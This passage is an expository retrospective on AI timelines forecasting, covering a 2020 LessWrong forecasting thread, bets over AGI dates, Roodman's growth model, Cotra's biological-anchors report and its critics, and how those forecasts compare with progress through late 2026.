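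Kokotajlo replied that other trends, extended in the same way, lead to AGI in less than five years. The growth in computation and the GPT results together suggested that within three years there would be a model a thousand times larger, performing at human level on almost all text-based tasks. SDM answered that even this would be an excellent text generator and not an agent. AGI in five years would require the scaling trend to continue and planning to emerge from it without a separate discovery, and SDM thought it unlikely that both would happen.

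Both methods depend on a judgement about planning that can't be derived from the trends. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes something like orthonormal's picture, in which each larger GPT gains new kinds of ability without a change of method. SDM's assumes that the items on Russell's list are separate problems. SDM also estimated a rate from only three successes, one of which hadn't happened yet, so the date of around 2050 is very rough.

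### The bet that Kokotajlo didn't want to win

A commenter proposed that the two bet on it. The midpoint of 39% and 5% is 22%, so the commenter suggested that SDM pay Kokotajlo $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and that Kokotajlo pay SDM $22 if it didn't.

Kokotajlo and SDM can both expect to profit because they disagree about the odds. By their own probabilities, Kokotajlo would expect to gain 0.39 × $78 − 0.61 × $22 = $17, and SDM would expect to gain 0.95 × $22 − 0.05 × $78 = $17. In general, each side's expected gain is the total stake multiplied by the difference between its probability and the halfway point between the two probabilities, here 17% of $100.

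Kokotajlo pointed out that the calculation treats a dollar after AGI as worth as much as a dollar before it. If he won, he expected either to be dead or to have much less need for money, so to him the offer was a 61% chance of paying $22 and a 39% chance of getting nothing useful, an expected loss of about $13. The same reasoning made the bet attractive to SDM, who wrote "I'll take that bet!" and added that if SDM lost, the times would be too exciting, terrifying or fatal for the money to matter. Kokotajlo never accepted the bet in the exchange, so it probably wasn't made.

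Kokotajlo did make other bets. He already had one at ten to one, $1,000 against $100, in which Jonas Vollmer lent him his possible winnings in advance. If Kokotajlo lost, he would repay the loan with interest in 2030. If he won, the other party would repay it. He regarded even this as an expensive loan that he might never have to repay. In a separate bet, someone paid him $1,000 upfront, and he agreed to return $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030. That October, under Amanda Ngo's *Betting Thread*, he was still offering to bet on his timelines but asked people to keep the stakes small. His bets are good evidence that he meant what he said, but the terms he accepted don't show his probabilities, because they also depend on how little he expected to value the winnings.

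### Shah's answer

Shah took part in the thread himself, separately from the newsletter. AN #115, in early September, covered the thread in one sentence, which mentioned that it had twelve forecasts so far. Shah added no opinion there.

In the thread, Shah wrote that he didn't know what people meant by AGI, and forecast transformative AI instead. He thought this more concrete but still fuzzy, since the date could be when developers finish training the model or when its economic effects appear. He first leaned towards the end of training but later preferred the economic effects, partly because many models might contribute. He took his curve from a quantitative model, adjusted it slightly for things the model left out, and promised to describe the model in a future issue. The model was Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, which estimates the computation needed for transformative AI from quantities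 in biology.

Shah later moved his median to roughly 2045. He now gave more weight to the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. He also noted that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. Developers who had trained a model would therefore have enough computation to run it many times, and might get the same results from many attempts by a weaker model as from a few by a stronger one. But he thought he had underrated the delays from regulation and from making systems reliable. He then found that his median in 2019 had been around 2040, so even his shortened forecast was later than the one he held before reading Cotra's report.

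### What the organisers learned

Ngo reviewed the results in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*. Fourteen people had posted forecasts, with medians running from June 2030 to after 2100. She grouped their reasons and took the typical dates people attached to each group. Those who considered AGI from the current paradigm mostly placed it between 2023 and 2033, and AGI after a paradigm change between 2035 and 2060. Reasons for putting AGI after 2100 included a decision not to build it, a catastrophe, and the problem being too hard.

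Two people changed their forecasts in the thread, and others told Ngo that they had changed their minds elsewhere. Pace had first given a 30% chance that humanity would reach a stable state in which nobody could build AGI alone, and would then take as long as it needed to work on alignment. Adele Lopez found this "wildly optimistic". Pace agreed, and the new forecast gave only 15% to everything that might push AGI past 2100, including civilisational collapse. It put 20% on current work leading to AGI within 15 years, 55% on 2035 to 2070, and 10% on the rest of the century. The format helped here because a reader could see one surprising number and challenge it. NunoSempere thought the curves in general had peaks that were too sharp and tails that were too short, given that AI research had stalled before and could stall again.

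Ngo thought the loose definition of AGI had worked surprisingly well because it showed what people meant by the term. But it makes the average hard to interpret, and she offered the combined dates "mostly for curiosity's sake". One forecaster, whose median was 2079, predicted the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress, and expected a long delay between impressive demonstrations and real economic performance. Mati Roy predicted when an AI would be better than any living human at any task, and gave a 52% chance that this would never happen. On later reflection, Roy expected an AI that could beat people at any *game* much sooner, and concluded that the hard part was specifying tasks well enough for an AI to do them. That is close to Wentworth's argument about GPT-3, and it means that Roy's original forecast was partly about alignment.

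A commenter on the review called the numbers meaningless because AGI could mean anything from a collection of systems able to replace most menial jobs to one system that can do everything any human can, without training or extra cost. Some readers wanted a question about economic growth instead. The forecasting site Metaculus had one on when growth would become transformative. Another commenter cited its median as 2093, then reported that it had jumped to 2189 within a week. A clearer question would have made the LessWrong forecasts easier to compare, but it might not have made them more stable.

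The mixture is also a poor guide to what AI researchers believed. Its fourteen forecasters were LessWrong readers who wanted to post a timeline, and its weights came from votes by readers, who could vote for an interesting argument as easily as for a good forecast. The curves were not independent either, since people could see earlier answers before drawing their own. NunoSempere built a forecast from datscilly's, adjusted it partly in light of Kokotajlo's, and then noticed that it looked much like the average. Perez suggested asking everyone for two curves, one made before seeing anyone else's and one made after.

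## Open Philanthropy's models and how the 2020 forecasts stand in 2026

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early work on AI safety, needed its own answer to the thread's question because it was deciding how much to spend on AI. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, thought a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was reasonable, which was an important part of the case for making AI a focus area. That is probably why the foundation's later forecasts often include a figure for 2036. By 2019 it was planning to give away much more and wanted to examine the question properly. Two of its researchers produced models, David Roodman before the August thread and Ajeya Cotra after it.

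### Roodman's growth curve

Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory", which Nicholas summarised in the Alignment Newsletter that summer, doesn't model AI at all. Its subject is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to the present. If growth were exponential, output would double at regular intervals. Over this long stretch the doublings get closer together, which means that the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. The simplest equation with this property is

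dY/dt = aY^(1+b),

where Y is gross world product and a and b are positive constants. Its solution is Y = [ab(T − t)]^(−1/b), which goes to infinity at the date T. Roodman's fit puts T near 2047. That is also the median year of the LessWrong mixture, but only by coincidence.

Roodman's explanation is that people reinvest part of what they produce in better technology, which lets them produce more. Standard growth models leave out this feedback loop. He also fitted a version of his model with random shocks, to see how unusual each period's growth was given everything before it. Growth in and after the Industrial Revolution was above the model's 90th percentile, and growth over the last 30 years was at around the 25th. A good model should underestimate growth about as often as it overestimates it, but this one erred in the same direction for long stretches. Nicholas added that an ordinary exponential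 fits the past 70 years quite well, and didn't know which curve to extend. Shah concluded that explosive growth was plausible, though it would eventually reach a limit.

A LessWrong reader asked why AGI should arrive just in time to keep the economy on a growth curve that dates back to ancient times. Whatever drove growth in the first towns would also have to produce AGI in this century rather than the 19th or the 23rd. Reinvestment in technology might be the common cause, but a technology that improves thinking is unlike earlier ones. Roodman's model therefore makes a growth explosion this century seem less outlandish, but it is almost no help in predicting the decade.

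### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong in September 2020. She warned that the numbers were still changing and asked people not to share the graphs in isolation. Shah's description of the report filled nearly all of AN #121 in October. For each future year, the model estimates the probability that training a transformative system would take less computation than somebody could afford.

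Cotra estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, then adjusted this figure for machines built with 2020 methods. Human-made devices tend to use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but GPT-3 seemed more sophisticated than a bee, whose brain does only somewhat less computation than GPT-3. She settled on ten times the brain's figure, or 10^16 operations a second. A model doing that much computation would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

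Next she needed the amount of training data. From published scaling results, Cotra estimated that it grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, which gives about 10^13 data points. But a data point can take very different amounts of time. A model that predicts words gets feedback on each word, while one that runs research projects might have to work for months before anybody could tell it how well it had done. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon. If it is H seconds, training takes

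10^16 × 10^13 × H = 10^29 × H operations.

Her full distributions centre on about 10^30 × H. She thought H could be anything from one second to 32 years, a range that can change the answer by nine orders of magnitude. She split the range into three paths, added three more from other biological quantities, and gave each a probability of being the one that succeeds with the least compute.

| Path | What it assumes | Weight |
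|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback within about 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, feedback within up to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has information, with a long horizon | 10% |
| Lifetime | About the computation a brain does in 32 years, adjusted upwards | 5% |
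| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since evolution began | 10% |
| None | No path works | 10% |

Three trends then make the required computation affordable. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation halves every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion by 2025, then doubles every two years until it approaches 1% of the largest country's GDP.

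If these trends continue to 2050, a rough calculation has the price of computation halving twelve times, which makes it about 4,000 times cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computation needed twelve times, for another factor of 4,000. Spending rises from GPT-3's $5 million to perhaps $500 billion, a factor of 100,000. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so a developer in 2050 could afford the equivalent of about 5 × 10^35, near the top of the medium-horizon range. Cotra's figures are lower because her trends level off.

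Cotra's model gave a median of 2052 for when someone could afford to build the system. Problems with data or reliability could delay it past that date, and someone could find a cheaper route sooner. Cotra guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out and rounded to 2050. She considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest. She put the probability by 2036 at about 15%, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022).

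Shah changed little and got a median of about 2055. He dropped the genome path and moved weight from long horizons to shorter ones, which made his forecast earlier. But he thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was closer to an upper bound than a prediction, and he allowed extra time for making systems aligned and reliable and for a public backlash.

Karnofsky later combined Cotra's model with expert surveys and a method based on how long AI research had been going. According to a participant in a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Rose Hadshar wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and 67% by 2100. The LessWrong mixture gave about 30% by 2036 and had a median of 2047. Karnofsky's median was about 13 years later, even though his milestone was arguably easier. Machines that merely work alongside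 people could count as transformative, while the thread asked about human-level AGI. His forecast was later partly because the method based on the length of AI research, which takes no account of GPT-3, gave only 8% by 2036.

### The dispute over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about AI risk since long before deep learning, rejected the whole approach. He didn't trust biological quantities to show how much computation AGI needs, and he expected a new kind of algorithm to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that AGI would probably come before 2050 even if deep learning needed another 30 years to get there, because the many people looking for something better would probably find it first. He offered few dates, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

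The evolution anchor was the easiest to criticize, since more than 90% of its computation happens in nematodes, tiny worms with little bearing on how people evolved. Scott Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the extreme anchors cancel out. If you keep only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, the forecast hardly changes. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens at the other. The two might cancel out, but nobody would trust the forecast in between. The comparison is harsh on the brain anchor, which people can judge separately, but the fact that the extremes cancel out is no evidence for the anchor that remains.

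Karnofsky accepted most of the complaints. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he conceded that the method needs many uncertain assumptions and has little history behind it, but still considered it the best available. In a reply to sceptics, he argued that it is for putting bounds on timelines, not for picking a date. A reviewer of the draft thought the method's great merit was that critics could use it too. For example, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a larger requirement and a different trend. Kokotajlo similarly kept the framework but replaced the biology-based estimates with his own estimate of the computation AGI would take.

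Shah returned to the model in AN #173, in July 2022, after DeepMind's Chinchilla changed the scaling results it relied on. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and was trained on four times the data. It did better on a wide range of tests with the same amount of computation, so anyone extending a trend in performance should expect AGI sooner. But Cotra's model bases the number of parameters on the brain, and Chinchilla implied that each parameter needs more data than she had assumed. A commenter under a LessWrong link to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, calculated the effect. If data grows in proportion to parameters instead of to the power 0.8, a model 100,000 times larger needs (10^5)^0.2 = 10 times more computation than Cotra thought, a delay of a few years. Shah noted that one could also lower the estimate of how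 large a model transformative AI needs, but saw no obvious reason to. A result that made models better for the same computation could therefore move this forecast later, which is a good reason to be wary of updating one input at a time.

That August, Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. In an early 2021 question-and-answer session, she had been asked to suppose that it arrived in 2025, well before her median. She guessed that a horizon of about one word and about 10 trillion parameters would have been enough, and that the system would be a scaled-up predictor of text or code, perhaps with some simple planning or search.

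Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can aim directly at a fixed benchmark, and admitted that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Epoch AI estimates that progress at the frontier has been about threefold a year, which is a halving about every eight months. She was close on spending and hardware prices. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective computation has grown 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that she and a successor model by Tom Davidson had assumed. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the assumed rate and 12 at the actual one. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

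This is good evidence that the framework was useful. But 2030 is also a forecast, so the corrected model matches current opinion and hasn't yet been confirmed by events. The original model did badly even as a set of bounds, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn had noticed part of the problem. He argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain trends, and in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* his median for AGI became 2030 or earlier.

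Yudkowsky was closer on the date. Whether he was right about the reason depends on how one classifies test-time computation, which means having a model work through a problem at length before answering. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* treats it as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. A commenter there thought it had provided roughly two years of progress almost free but would soon cost more than hiring people. Test-time computation looks more like an extension of deep learning than a replacement for it, so the early-success half of Yudkowsky's argument explains most of why he has been closer so far.

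### How the thread's forecasts have done

Tim Dettmers's forecast is the easiest in the LessWrong thread to check because he gave a ceiling of about a hundredfold more from hardware and at most another hundredfold from better network designs. Both limits were too low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took more than 10^26 operations to train, over 300 times GPT-3's total. Some of that increase came from buying more chips and running them for longer, which Dettmers had expected to stop helping. Algorithmic gains of threefold a year pass a hundredfold in a little over four years. Dettmers also claimed that AGI is impossible on classical computers, but he required it to make no silly mistakes. Nobody has built such a system, and more computation can't prove that it's impossible.

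Ethan Perez's stages have held up well. He expected human-level language by early 2023, vision by early 2027 and action in the world by early 2029. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and whether it or its successor the following spring was "human-level" depends on the test. Vision and action on computers both came earlier than he expected. GPT-5 learned from images and text together from the start of its training, and by April 2026 Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) noted in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The last step in Perez's argument, that one system with all these abilities would be AGI, remains open. He gave that whole route only a 25% chance, which now looks low.

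SDM doubted that planning would emerge from larger language models without a separate discovery. If SDM meant that systems built on language models would stay text generators, that was wrong, because they now carry out software projects that take people hours. But developers did not rely on scale alone. They also used reinforcement learning and test-time computation, and SDM could fairly call either one the missing discovery. Reinforcement learning was decades old in 2020, though, and Perez's definition of prosaic AGI allowed for combining existing techniques. SDM's dates have held up less well than the argument about planning. SDM forecast that three of Stuart Russell's breakthroughs, including cumulative learning and the discovery of new kinds of action, would take until about the 2050s, but AI systems have since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

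Daniel Kokotajlo had given AGI about a 33% chance of arriving by 2026. By his own reckoning it hasn't, but this counts only slightly against him because he had thought that the more likely outcome. He had also told SDM that trends pointed to a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 within three years. That more specific prediction failed, as GPT-4, released in 2023, used only about 65 times the computation. His 39% for AGI before 2030 is still unresolved. By early 2021 his median was already around 2032, and he has been revising it in public ever since.

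### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In that scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

Over 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and then to November 2027. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant firing all its human software engineers. The last figure, from August, drew partly on a new method explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). If AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, is 1. An Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup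 of about 20, so the gain has to reach 19. If it doubles every five months, that takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall forecast was earlier because he also used other methods. Eli Lifland, working from the same evidence, had a median of January 2030.

In November METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was probably responsible for around 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

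All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI than on the best human researchers without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They wrote the post quickly, and the largest single influence on it was METR's estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. They are right to treat the report as important, but their forecast moved so much because of this one report that it could easily move back.

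Others have also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

By contrast, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reported a median of 2050 for AGI in its June 2026 round. Part of the gap is because the panel answered months before METR's estimate, but more of it is probably because the forecasts answered different questions. LEAP used a demanding definition of AGI, while the AI Futures dates are for software and research work inside AI companies and assume development goes as fast as is technically possible.

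The institute's 2022 tournament shows how much wording can matter. In a survey afterwards, its superforecasters, who had strong records on shorter-term questions, gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They gave only a 3.8% chance that transformative AI, defined by world output growing more than 15% in a year, would arrive by then. But in the tournament itself, they had given a 50% chance that by 2060 a single system could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a difficult video game.

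Recent results favour the forecasters who expected faster progress on capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including those he made as a member of the LEAP panel. He was more optimistic than most, but expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

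But Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. The same 18 months therefore give good reason to discount slow forecasts if AGI is defined by what a system can do on a computer, but are much weaker evidence if it is defined by economic growth, because growth depends on how quickly companies and governments put these systems to use.
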